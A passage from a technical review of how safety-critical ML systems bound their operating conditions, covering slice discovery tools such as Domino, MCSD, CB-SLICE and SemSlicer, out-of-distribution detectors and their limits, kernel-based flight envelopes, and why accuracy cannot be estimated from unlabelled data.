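However, the ratio has no limit for a factor absent from the tests. Warm air was absent from the training data in the flight example, and rings almost never occurred in KataGo's ordinary games. Shrinking the envelope helps in such cases only if the factor happens to be concentrated in the cells the developer removed.

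A smaller envelope also can't be more accurate than its best cell. In the three-cell example, no envelope does better than 99%, the accuracy on dry roads by day. If the application needs 99.9%, the developer has to find an attribute that isolates inputs the model handles more accurately, or improve the model. Narrowing the runway detector's landing cone, for instance, would help only if errors were rarer near its centre.

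Something else also has to handle the inputs that a small envelope rejects. A screening clinic can send rejected mammograms to radiologists, and Kaakai and colleagues list a similar option for aircraft, routing the input to an alternative function. The developer then has to show that the alternative works on the rejected inputs, which may include the hardest ones.

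## Can failure regions be found automatically and put into words?

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the chest-drain problem by going through a network's mistakes. Slice discovery is an attempt to automate that work. A program takes a trained model and labelled examples, and returns groups of examples on which the model does badly, preferably groups that a person can describe. If this worked reliably, developers could turn each description into a condition of the envelope without guessing what to look for.

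Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define the task formally. Let S be 1 for the examples in a slice and 0 for all others. The model underperforms on the slice if

accuracy where S = 1 < accuracy where S = 0 − ε

The margin ε depends on the application, and the tests use 10 percentage points. The slice must also be coherent, meaning that its members share a concept that an expert in the field would recognise. Otherwise the task would be trivial, because the set of all the model's mistakes would qualify, with an error rate of 100%.

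The program's output is a set of rules that each accept or reject an example. The search succeeds if every real slice has a rule for which

share of accepted examples that belong to the slice > β

where β is a threshold set in advance. A rule that picks out ten members of a slice and misses a thousand others therefore passes. The rule may also use the true label, which makes some slices hard to turn into operating conditions. "Collapsed lungs without a chest drain" is a valid slice, but a hospital doesn't know which patients have a collapsed lung before it runs the model. Its envelope could only exclude every X-ray without a drain, including those of healthy people.

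### How Domino works

Domino first converts each input into a list of numbers that gives its position in a space shared by images and text. For ordinary photographs it uses CLIP, which was trained to place an image and its caption close together. For chest X-rays and brain-wave recordings, Eyuboglu and colleagues used similar models trained on medical reports.

It then sorts the examples into clusters with a mixture model. This assumes that each cluster has its own typical position, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of model predictions. If z is an example's position, y its true label and ŷ the model's prediction, the fitting procedure looks for the clusters that maximise

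sum over examples of log [ sum over clusters j of P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ ]

The number γ sets how much the labels and predictions count in the clustering. Suppose an image of a bird lies equally close to two clusters of the same size, both containing only birds. The model answered "no bird" for 90% of the images in cluster A and 30% of those in cluster B. If it also answered "no bird" for this image, the image is 3^γ times as likely to belong to A as to B. This ratio is 1 when γ = 0, so the predictions have no effect, and 27 when γ = 3. A large γ gives clusters whose images share a kind of mistake but may look less alike.

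Finally, Domino describes each cluster in words. It averages the positions of the cluster's images, subtracts the average position of the cluster's most common class, and returns the phrase that best matches the difference. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a cluster of birds would often just be "bird". Domino can only choose from a prepared list of thousands of phrases.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases, each with a dataset, a model and a planted slice. They planted the slices by making a subclass rare in the training data, correlating a cue with the label, or mislabeling some members of a subclass. Domino found 36% of the planted slices, and earlier methods found at most 23%. They scored the names Domino gave to slices only on natural images, where it ranked the slice's name or a synonym first in about 35% of cases with a rare subclass, 41% with a cue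 and 39% with wrong labels. The right name was among the top ten phrases in 49% to 57% of cases.

Domino missed nearly two thirds of the named slices that the researchers knew were there. On slices with a planted cue, a much simpler method that grouped examples by true label and the classifier's prediction beat Domino's mixture model. This is probably because a classifier that treats sky as a sign of birds makes one kind of mistake, and most of the pictures with that mistake show sky.

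### Later methods

Domino's formula doesn't measure coherence, so its clusters are coherent only indirectly. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose a measure of coherence that needs no slice labels. They link each example to its nearest neighbours in an embedding space such as CLIP's. A slice's compactness is the average number of neighbours its members have within the slice. If every image has ten neighbours and members have an average of eight inside the slice, the compactness is 8.

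Their method, MCSD, gives each example a weight w between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

sum of w × loss + λ × sum over linked pairs of w × w′

where the loss measures how wrong the model was, λ sets the importance of compactness, and the total weight can't exceed a fixed share of the dataset. They compared it with Domino on 886 of the planted cases. The table shows how many of the ten examples that each method ranked highest belonged to the planted slice, a score called precision-at-10.

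| How the researchers planted the slice | Domino | MCSD |
|---|---|---|
| Cue that goes along with the label | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Rare subclass | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Wrong labels | 51.7% | 60.6% |

MCSD also works for object detectors. On a driving dataset, it found a group of pedestrians on whom a detector's average precision was 53.8%, against 71.4% overall, and the sample images from that group all showed night scenes. A person writing an envelope would have thought of night anyway. MCSD found a less obvious group in a collection of celebrity portraits. A blond-hair classifier was right on 98.2% of the people without blond hair, but on only 75.7% of a group that turned out to be women photographed in vintage styles. MCSD doesn't describe the groups it finds, so Yu and colleagues did that by looking at the pictures (and, for a dataset of online comments, by asking ChatGPT and then checking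 its answer).

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that most methods take their descriptions of failures from a separate language model, so the descriptions may have nothing to do with why the model under study failed. They instead use concept bottleneck models, which predict describable concepts, such as "asymmetry" for a skin mark, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE sets each concept to present or absent and records how much the final prediction changes. It clusters the model's mistakes by the scores of the most influential concepts, then describes each cluster by the concepts that most affect which cluster a mistake falls into.

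The next table compares CB-SLICE with Domino on the same concept bottleneck models, whose parts were all trained together. It reports precision-at-10 and the share of the whole matching cluster that belongs to the planted slice.

| Dataset | CB-SLICE, top ten | CB-SLICE, whole cluster | Domino, top ten | Domino, whole cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 83% | 76% | 62% | 24% |
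| Celebrity portraits | 84% | 66% | 64% | 53% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 91% | 86% | 86% | 40% |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 100% | 95% | 41% | 2% |

Domino's results on birds show that the top ten pictures in a cluster can look right even when most of the cluster is something else. Someone who used that cluster to draw a boundary would put it in the wrong place.

In all four datasets used to test CB-SLICE, the concepts the model learned included the planted cue, such as the background behind the bird or the colour red for the digits. A developer would often lack a concept list that includes the cause of the failure. The test therefore shows that the method can pick the right concept from a list, but it gives little evidence about factors missing from the list. Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs complete and faithful concept labels.

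Object detectors add a difficulty, because whether they miss an object may depend on what is next to it or in front of it. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to suggest conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", and adds others drawn from descriptions of the images. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits each condition, and GH-ESD keeps the conditions for which errors become more frequent as the score rises. On a benchmark built from real errors by four detectors, its precision-at-10 was 0.73, against 0.63 for the best rival. However, it looks for the steepest rise across many small windows of the data, which is often steep by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter check that requires a statistically significant correlation.

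### Whether people describe the slices correctly

Precision-at-10 doesn't measure whether a developer who looks at a slice will draw the right conclusion. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested this in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) with 15 computer science students who had machine learning experience. The students looked at an image classifier's failures to recognise aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli in everyday photographs.

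Each student saw 12 groups of 20 photographs, with the model's mistakes marked, and wrote a description of each group that matched as many of its photographs as possible. A third of the groups came from Domino and a third from PlaneSpot, which clusters examples on a two-dimensional map of the model's internal features. The rest were random selections of mistakes. The students didn't know which method had produced a group.

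Johnson and colleagues then tested the 180 descriptions. They used CLIP to look for photographs of the same object that matched each description, checked up to 40 of them by hand, and measured the model's accuracy on those. A description counted as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the object in general. For 44 descriptions they couldn't find 15 matching photographs, which left 136.

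| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Photographs that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |

Both methods produced significantly more fitting photographs than random mistakes did. For the share of correct descriptions, only the difference between Domino and random mistakes was statistically significant. Domino was useful, but more than a quarter of the descriptions it led to were wrong, and students who saw random mistakes named a real weakness about a third of the time.

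The students had no good way to tell which of their descriptions were wrong. When a description fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, it was correct 60% of the time, almost the same as the 61% for all the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. Students also often disagreed about what they were looking at. Three of them saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups. ("Broccoli on pizza" was one that they agreed on.)

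The study is small, and its results for individual descriptions are noisy. If a model's true accuracy on a group is 70%, its measured accuracy on 15 photographs is typically off by about 12 points, which is large relative to the 20-point threshold. The 44 untested descriptions concern conditions that were rare in the dataset, where a weakness would be hardest to confirm.

### Why a coherent group can mislead

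*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) explains the problem with photographs of zebras. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the zebras that appear with people. A discovery method looks for groups with many errors, so it may return only the 10% the model missed. A person looking at these pictures would see that they all show zebras with people, and could wrongly conclude that the model fails on all such pictures. An envelope that excluded zebras with people would give up nine correct answers for each error it prevented.

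The missing information is how common the feature is among all inputs:

error rate with the feature = share of errors that have the feature × overall error rate / share of inputs that have the feature

If a model misses 10% of all zebras, and 60% of the missed ones appear with people, its error rate on zebras with people can't be worked out from the mistakes alone. It also depends on how many of the recognised zebras appear with people. If half of all zebra photographs include people, the error rate with people is 0.6 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 12%, hardly worse than average. If a tenth of them do, it is 60%.

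CB-SLICE clusters only mistakes, so it can't tell these cases apart without a further check. This matters for one of its planted slices, land birds photographed over water, where the model got about 80% of the birds right. Konforti and colleagues conclude that the background alone doesn't explain the errors, and that the model also wrongly predicted that the misclassified birds were medium-sized, which in this dataset nearly always means a water bird. This is a better explanation than "land birds over water", but it's useless as an operating condition because it describes what happens inside the model, which nobody can check in a photograph beforehand.

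Johnson and colleagues think the methods mislead in this way because they are built to return groups with high error rates. Chance makes this worse, because a search through hundreds of candidate groups will find some where the model did badly by bad luck, and the error rate measured on those same examples will be higher than the model's true error rate on those groups.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) describes JANUS, a procedure for checking whether an apparent failure region could be due to chance. JANUS takes a fixed list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a question is long, and measures how much the error rate differs between examples with and without each property. It then shuffles the yes and no labels among the examples to see how large a difference chance can produce. If a property's difference is larger than those from shuffling, it must also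 show a gap of at least 10 points in the same direction on a separate set of examples.

The method was tested on a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. In an artificial task where the model looked up codes in tables, the method confirmed six patterns, five of which concerned long chains of look-ups. The model's error rate was 65% on long chains and 7.5% on short ones. On samples from two public benchmarks, the method confirmed none of the 48 properties tested, although SliceLine, an older search method, found groups with high error rates in the same data.

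The model may still have had weak spots there. The samples contained only 150 and 115 questions, and Repantis and colleagues simulated how often JANUS would confirm a real difference in samples of that size. It confirmed a 10-point gap less than 4% of the time, and the gap had to reach 36 to 47 points before it succeeded in 80% of simulations. A developer with a few hundred labelled examples can look for weak groups, but will rarely be able to confirm any except the very worst.

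### Starting from a phrase

A developer can avoid the zebra problem by starting with a phrase and finding all the examples that match it. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that does this. To check whether a filter for toxic comments treats texts about Muslims worse than others, for example, the user types "Muslim". A large language model helps turn the phrase into a yes-or-no question with a few worked examples, and a smaller, cheaper model answers the question for every text in the dataset. The matching texts include those the filter classified correctly as well as its errors, so the error rate is meaningful.

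Keyword search is a poor substitute. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location, and a longer pattern that took a lot of manual work found 65%.

Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 groups of texts whose members they already knew. They scored it by F1, which is 100% if SemSlicer gathers every member and nothing else. It averaged 71.6% when run automatically and 75.9% when a person edited the question. The automatic version cost about $1.70 per phrase for 6,000 texts, compared with the $432 they estimate for human labellers.

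SemSlicer's groups were accurate enough to find weaknesses. Seven of the 26 true groups had significantly lower accuracy than their dataset as a whole, and SemSlicer identified all seven, with one false alarm. Even a badly gathered group can reveal a weakness. SemSlicer's group of comments about women had an F1 of only 42.5%, but the filter's accuracy was 89.4% on that group and 87.3% on the true group, compared with 93.5% overall. The wrongly included texts reduced the gap from 6.2 points to 4.1, and could have hidden a smaller weakness.

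A rule of this sort uses only the text, not the right answer, so an operator could also apply it to new inputs while the model is in use. Whether a text is about women doesn't depend on the filter, so the groups stay valid after retraining and the developer only has to score the new model on them. Domino's clusters depend on the old model's predictions, so the developer would have to recompute them.

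SemSlicer's weak point is that someone has to supply the phrase. All 26 phrases came from the datasets or their documentation. Yang and colleagues also let a researcher use SemSlicer on the researcher's own project, where the phrase "gender" returned many texts that merely contained a pronoun. The researcher then realised that power imbalance between people was what mattered, and the phrase "power imbalance" gave useful groups. People can thus improve a phrase by looking at the results, but only if it was close enough to begin with.

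Slice discovery and semantic slicing can therefore be used together. Domino can suggest a phrase, and SemSlicer, or the CLIP search that Johnson and colleagues used for photographs, can test it. People can also help between these steps. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Wald and colleagues had a program choose errors that might belong together and ask an annotator to confirm them. For several groups of toxic comments, this method reached competitive accuracy with 2% to 10% of the available labels.

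### Failures without a name

All these success rates were measured on failures that already had names. Domino's planted slices come from existing labels and categories, and CB-SLICE's come from two known weaknesses per dataset. For the GH-ESD benchmark, three experts studied the real errors and defined 42 groups. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers wherever an error fell outside those groups. This makes scoring fair, but it also removes the failures that the experts couldn't categorize.

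Benchmarks are designed this way because you need a complete list of the true weak groups to count how many a method missed, or how many of its findings are false. Plumb and colleagues point out that nobody can draw up such a list for real photographs. They instead made simple pictures of squares, circles and text, and trained models to detect squares, using deliberately wrong labels for chosen combinations such as "a square and a circle". The models were right about 99% of the time elsewhere and almost never on the chosen combinations, so the list of weak groups was complete.

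Real weaknesses are rarely so clear-cut, and several can overlap. *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings* (2023) reports that existing methods struggled on these pictures once a model had several blind spots. Yu and colleagues also warn that benchmarks built on existing labels can miss failures that the labels don't capture. Their compactness measure needs no labels, but it gives higher scores to groups of neighbouring examples, so a failure scattered across the space would score badly even if it were systematic.

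Some failures probably can't be put into words easily. Models lost accuracy on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set although people could hardly tell the new photographs from the old ones. Nobody has a short description of the ordinary photographs on which D'Amour and colleagues' retrained networks disagreed, or of the errors in Gilmer and colleagues' two-sphere task. A slice discovery method might return clusters in all of these cases, and people could probably describe some of them, but Gannamaneni and colleagues note that it isn't always clear which concept a cluster stands for.

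A search also can't find failures that its examples don't contain. *FailureAtlas* (2025) criticizes methods that label and divide up a fixed test set for this limitation, and proposes an active search for failures in text-to-image models. Testers of these models can write any prompt, but someone testing a tumour or pedestrian detector would have to collect or simulate the missing images.

### What a partial list is good for

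A list of failure regions seems useful even if it is incomplete, provided that developers test each description on a full set of matching examples before acting on it. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a developer who learns that a model misses stop signs in snow can collect snowy pictures or delay the launch in snowy regions. The developer doesn't need to know every other weakness first. Acting on a wrong description wastes effort and may make the model worse for other groups.

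Developers can also measure how much a list of failure regions leaves out, even if they can't name the remaining failures. In one of Gannamaneni and colleagues' tests, a detector missed about 6% of pedestrians overall and 22% in its worst group, which held 14% of them. That group therefore accounts for roughly half of the misses (0.14 × 0.22 / 0.06 = 51%). If the developers fixed it completely, the detector would still miss about 3.4% of the pedestrians outside the group. The true gain would be somewhat smaller, because the search chose the group for its high error rate.

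That leftover rate is an ordinary average, and a tester can check it on a fresh, representative sample. It doesn't show whether the remaining misses are scattered or many share an unnamed cause. Eyuboglu and colleagues worry that tools like theirs could give developers a "false sense of security", and advise them to keep running standard tests on representative data as well.

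## Can a boundary learned from data replace the stated one?

A program can draw a boundary from the training data even when developers can't describe a failure well enough to list it as a condition. It measures how far each new input is from the training examples and rejects the input if it is too far away. Chemists already do this with molecular fingerprints. For images and text, engineers usually measure the distance between the model's internal representations of the inputs.

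### Scoring an input by its distance from the training data

A neural network converts an input into successive lists of numbers. The numbers in the last list before the output are called features, and a final step combines them into one number per class, called a logit. Inputs of the same class tend to get similar features, so the training examples form clusters. A feature-based detector stores a summary of these clusters and rejects any new input whose features are farther from them than a set threshold. Building the detector doesn't require examples of bad inputs.

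Let z be the features of a new input x. The Mahalanobis score is

D(x) = smallest value, over all classes c, of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

where μ_c is the average of the features for class c and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary around those averages. A gap counts for more in a direction where the training examples vary little. The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of the clusters:

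R(x) = distance from z to its k-th closest training example

Suppose a network has two features, and training cats average (0, 0) with a variance of 4 in the first feature and 0.25 in the second. A new image A at (4, 0) has a Mahalanobis score of 16/4 = 4, and an image B at (0, 2) has a score of 4/0.25 = 16. If the features follow a bell curve, 95% of cats score below 6, so a detector with that threshold accepts A and rejects B, although B is half as far from the centre. A detector that uses the nearest-neighbour score, here the distance to the third-closest training cat, could do the opposite. If that distance is 1.5 for A but only 0.4 for B, because a few odd training cats share B's unusual feature, a threshold of 1 rejects A and accepts B.

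Other detectors use the logits instead of the features. One common score is the highest class probability. Another is the energy score, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits (signed here so that a high score means "familiar").

| Image | Cat logit | Dog logit | Highest probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 8 | 1 | 99.9% | 8.0 |
| Something with weak signs of a cat | 1 | −6 | 99.9% | 1.0 |
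| Cat and dog together | 8 | 8 | 50% | 8.7 |

The highest probability depends only on the difference between the logits, so it flags the third image and passes the second. The energy score flags the second and passes the third.

Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. They also report the AUC, here the probability that the detector scores a random unfamiliar input as stranger than a random familiar one.

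### Errors that a perfect detector would miss

A detector of unfamiliar inputs is useful for safety only if it catches the model's errors. Guérin and colleagues tested whether such detectors do, using three collections of small images: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of photographed house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets contained new classes, three contained the original images after brightening, blurring or pixelating, and three contained images altered by attacks designed to fool the network. With two network designs, this made 54 tests.

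They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, one that rejects every image from the unfamiliar set and accepts every image from the familiar one. It should do best on images of new classes, because the network always misclassifies them. Yet it missed more than 7% of the network's errors in the median test of this kind. It missed a larger share in the tests with altered images, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

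The 7% depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. If a share s of the inputs belongs to new classes and the model's accuracy on the rest is a, a perfect detector catches this share of the errors:

s / (s + (1 − s) × (1 − a))

When half the inputs belong to new classes (s = 0.5) and accuracy on familiar classes is 92.5%, the detector catches 93% of errors. When only 1% of inputs belong to new classes, it catches 12%, because nearly all the errors are on familiar inputs. Benchmarks with many new-class inputs therefore overstate the share of errors a detector would catch where such inputs are rare.

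Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. Two used features (the Mahalanobis score and Outside-the-Box, which draws the smallest boxes that contain the training features) and four used logits. The ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch the model's errors or to catch unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but did not stand out in the same way on unfamiliar images. ReAct, which clips the highest feature values before computing a score, also showed its benefit most clearly on errors. Outside-the-Box needs no threshold, but for each of the other five monitors the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall. An operator without labels couldn't find that threshold, so these five would probably do worse in use.

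The images were tiny and the networks are now old, but a larger comparison, *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026), supports the same conclusion. It covers 21 detectors on 56 image models. Some detectors that use richer features, such as NNGuide and GRAM, were close to chance at separating a model's wrong answers from its right ones. A buyer who chose one of these detectors for its OOD score would get little protection against ordinary mistakes.

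Judging monitors by the errors they catch also suggests a way to improve them. One of the networks got 127 of its 50,000 training images wrong, and these tended to lie far from the clusters. Including them extends the accepted region to places where the model is known to fail. When Guérin and colleagues left such images out, Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, with almost no loss of precision. The gain was small but consistent across the tests.

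### When unfamiliar inputs get ordinary features

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that the whole approach is misconceived. A detector built on a classifier can measure whether an input's features are unusual or whether the classifier is unsure which label to give. Neither is the same as measuring whether the input came from a different source. Training a network to separate its own classes doesn't require it to learn what separates them from everything else.

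A network trained on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks classified them with 95% accuracy. When it was then given images of dogs, their features almost entirely overlapped those of the cats, since nothing in training had required the network to distinguish the two. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the three training classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

Li and colleagues measured how much of the problem lies in the features of networks trained on ImageNet. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has, and it still misclassified many of the harder images. They call its remaining error irreducible. That is slightly too strong, since a curved boundary or features from an earlier layer might do better, but the error is a fair sign that the features are missing information.

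Other errors come from having too many features. When the researchers used the unfamiliar images to choose the most informative directions in the feature space, the Mahalanobis AUC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one set of unfamiliar images were poor for others, and a developer doesn't know in advance which kind will turn up.

Detectors based on the logits fail differently. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so the network is rightly unsure which label applies. Logit scores separated these familiar images from unfamiliar ones with an AUC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about striped textures, which aren't an ImageNet class, as about ordinary ImageNet photographs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, detectors on 14 networks accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. A language model that classified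 the relation between two sentences with 96.3% accuracy accepted more than 92% of the examples from two other datasets.

Li and colleagues also examine the usual remedies:

- **Combining features and logits** helped on some datasets and models but not consistently.
- **Training the network to be unsure about a set of outside images** improved detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by over 10%.
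- **Adding an "anything else" class** worked only for things like its examples. A network taught keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else", handled bottles and cans but not hamsters.
- **Measuring the model's uncertainty about its own parameters**, for instance by comparing several trained networks, gets less useful with more training data. That uncertainty shrinks towards zero, while unfamiliar inputs go on existing.

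Directly estimating how common each input is doesn't solve the problem, as an example from the paper shows. Suppose that familiar inputs are single numbers from a bell curve centred on 0, and unfamiliar ones come from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data flags numbers far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUC of 0.86. Flagging only high numbers gives 0.92. Which rule is better depends on where the unfamiliar data lie, and that can't be learned from the familiar data.

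*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) proves that out-of-distribution detection can't be learned unless certain conditions hold. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that it can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap.

Li and colleagues, however, want to know whether an input comes from a different source, whereas someone running a safety-critical system mostly wants to know whether the answer is wrong. The dogs are a failure by both standards, because the network calls them cats. A detector that rejects the photographs with several objects makes a mistake by Li and colleagues' standard, but a safety engineer would want it to reject them if the network is wrong more often on such photographs, which seems likely.

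### Do better features solve the problem?

Direct rebuttals are hard to find. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) responds to the argument by name but describes its own finding as complementary. One benchmark had included a class from the training data among its "unfamiliar" images, and correcting this raised the AUC from 0.326 to 0.911. Some reported detector failures are therefore caused by errors in the benchmark, which is a reason to check benchmarks but doesn't affect the cats-and-dogs example.

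Some of the unevenness between networks is also easy to fix. The Mahalanobis score assumes that features follow bell curves, and in *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein link its erratic results to large differences in the length (norm) of the feature vectors. Rescaling every vector to the same length largely removes the problem.

The strongest case for a learned boundary comes from models pretrained on very large and varied collections of data, which are more likely to represent differences such as that between a cat and a dog. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that such models support strong detection of out-of-distribution inputs in both vision and language, without class labels. With the strongest models, the choice of detector made little difference. Checking a prompt this way added 5.4 milliseconds before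 a small language model began its answer.

Li and colleagues had already acknowledged that larger models and more data help, but the largest model they tested still lost over 5% to features that didn't distinguish familiar from unfamiliar images. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a newer and harder test, every supervised set-up accepted most of the unfamiliar images when the threshold was set to accept 95% of the familiar ones.

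Whether the features can separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones depends on how fine the distinction is. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) applies the Mahalanobis score to the features of DINOv2, a general image model, on eight specialised collections. The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that passed when 95% of familiar ones did.

| Familiar images | Images from another domain | New classes in the same domain |
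|---|---|---|
| Colon tissue | 0.35% | 100% |
| Food | 0.67% | 89.31% |
| Satellite images | 0.19% | 65.13% |
| Average of all eight | 1.09% | 81.21% |

This detector is excellent at rejecting photographs that don't show food but nearly useless at detecting dishes the classifier has never seen. A declared envelope can already specify "photographs of food". The learned boundary usefully enforces that condition automatically, but it hardly helps with the cases that were hard to write down.

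Classifiers trained from the start on one kind of image can fail to distinguish even a completely different kind. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) argues that a network trained only on X-rays gains nothing by representing that an image is an X-ray, and proves that under an idealised form of training it will discard that information entirely. A detector using the network's features may then accept images that aren't X-rays.

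The same split appears in materials science. *MOOD* (2026) covers five tasks in which a model predicts a material's properties. For three of them, even a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar materials could not tell the two apart from the model's features (AUC about 0.50), so no choice of distance measure would have helped much. For the other two tasks, the classifier reached an AUC of only 0.60, and the detectors averaged about 0.52.

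### An envelope built from recorded conditions

A learned boundary can use the operating conditions themselves, such as an aircraft's altitude and speed, instead of a network's features. Its shape then comes from records of where the system has operated. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) presents such a method, developed at the German Aerospace Center. Experts can usually give a range for each condition, but they find it much harder to describe how the conditions constrain one another.

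The method treats each recorded state as an anchor and surrounds it with a kernel, a smooth bump that is 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance. For a new state x with values x₁, x₂ and so on, the affinity to anchor i is

αᵢ(x) = exp( −½ × sum over conditions k of (x_k − x_ik)² / σ_ik )

where x_ik is the anchor's value for condition k and σ_ik sets how far its bump extends in that direction. The affinities of all N anchors combine into

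α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x))

The state is inside the envelope if α(x) is at least a threshold ζ.

Suppose the anchors are two recorded flights, at 10,000 and 11,000 feet, and each bump has a width of 1,000 feet. At 10,500 feet, each anchor gives an affinity of 0.88, and together they give 1 − 0.12² = 0.99. The combined affinity is 0.66 at 12,000 feet and 0.14 at 13,000 feet. A threshold of 0.5 would accept 10,500 and 12,000 feet and reject 13,000 feet.

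Combining affinities can also turn many weak ones into a strong one. A hundred anchors that each give an affinity of 0.05 produce a combined affinity of 0.994. Christensen and colleagues therefore remove repeated records before building the envelope, and they acknowledge that with fixed widths it can still bulge outwards where data are dense. They set the widths from the typical gap between neighbouring anchors, so that bumps in dense areas bridge the gaps while isolated anchors get much narrower bumps. If engineers know of states outside the envelope, the program shrinks the bumps responsible until the affinity at each of those states is below a limit.

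The threshold ζ comes from conformal prediction. The engineers hold back some recorded states and use them to set ζ so that a future state from the same source has at most a chosen chance, for example 10%, of being wrongly excluded.

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two parts of a future aircraft collision-avoidance system, one that advises on vertical manoeuvres and one that advises on horizontal manoeuvres. They built the envelopes from 622,110 and 385,925 recorded states, then checked each on a million further states. Half of these were spread evenly over a slightly widened range, and half were close to the anchors. The correct envelopes were known in advance.

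| | Vertical | Horizontal |
|---|---|---|
| Share of test states inside the true envelope | 78.9% | 73.8% |
| Accepted states that are truly inside | over 99% | over 99% |
| Truly inside states that the method accepts | 59.2% | 46.1% |

Almost every state the method accepted was valid, but it rejected 41% and 54% of the valid states, despite a 10% limit on wrongful rejections. That limit applies when states occur as often as they do in the flight records, and the test included many states far from any recorded flight. The method would therefore reject unusual but valid encounters far more often than the limit suggests, and a collision-avoidance system can't choose which encounters it faces.

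The method did avoid the main weakness of the convex hull, which fills in any hole in the data. When the researchers cut a region out of the vertical data, the hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the test points there. The kernel envelope accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% after they marked the region's points as outside. On two-dimensional shapes, its accuracy was close to, but no higher than, that of the best standard statistical method for enclosing data. Its advantage is that the same data always produce the same envelope, whatever their order, which makes the result easier to audit. High dimension is a problem for this method too. On a sparse five-dimensional test with a fixed threshold of 0.5, the envelope overlapped the true one by at most 3% with the default widths and by up to 59% with narrower bumps.

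### What the recorded conditions leave out

A kernel envelope gives two flights with the same recorded values the same affinity, even if they differ in other ways. An envelope built from altitude and Mach number would accept Kaakai and colleagues' warm-air flight with high affinity. The lower bound on disagreement for lists of conditions therefore applies to kernel envelopes too.

Measuring distance in a network's features avoids this limit in principle, since the network receives the whole image rather than a summary of it. But the X-rays of collapsed lungs without a chest drain were in the training data, so a detector of unfamiliar images would have had no basis for rejecting them, even though they were harder to classify.

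The other limit, which Christensen and colleagues state themselves, is that their kernel-based envelope reflects where operational data are dense, not which conditions are safe. It therefore includes dangerous conditions that appear in the records and excludes harmless ones that don't. If the records contain many flights through heavy rain and the model handles rain badly, more such data will only place rain more firmly inside the envelope. The experiments compared the learned envelope with the true one and did not count a model's errors on either side of the boundary.

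Engineers could feed the model's known test failures into the method as points to exclude. That would bring the envelope closer to the competence region, but only around those failures, and engineers would have to repeat the process after every retraining.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

When a monitor rejects more inputs than usual, it is a sign that something has changed. Knowing the model's accuracy under the new conditions would be much more useful, but although unlabelled inputs are usually plentiful, no method can work out accuracy from them alone.

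Suppose a clinic starts using a model that classifies skin marks as benign or malignant, and the clinic's images look unlike any in the labelled data. The model might be right on 95% of them, or on 65% if the clinic's patients have a rare condition that looks harmless. If the images, the model and the labelled data are the same in both cases, any accuracy estimate calculated from them is also the same, so it is wrong by at least 15 points in at least one case.

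In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove the general result that identifying a model's accuracy on new data is as hard as identifying the best possible predictor for that data. If some method could report the exact accuracy of any classifier on 1,000 unlabelled yes-or-no cases, you could flip the classifier's answer on one case and measure again. The accuracy would rise or fall by 0.1 percentage points, which would reveal the right answer for that case. Repeating this for every case would label the whole set.

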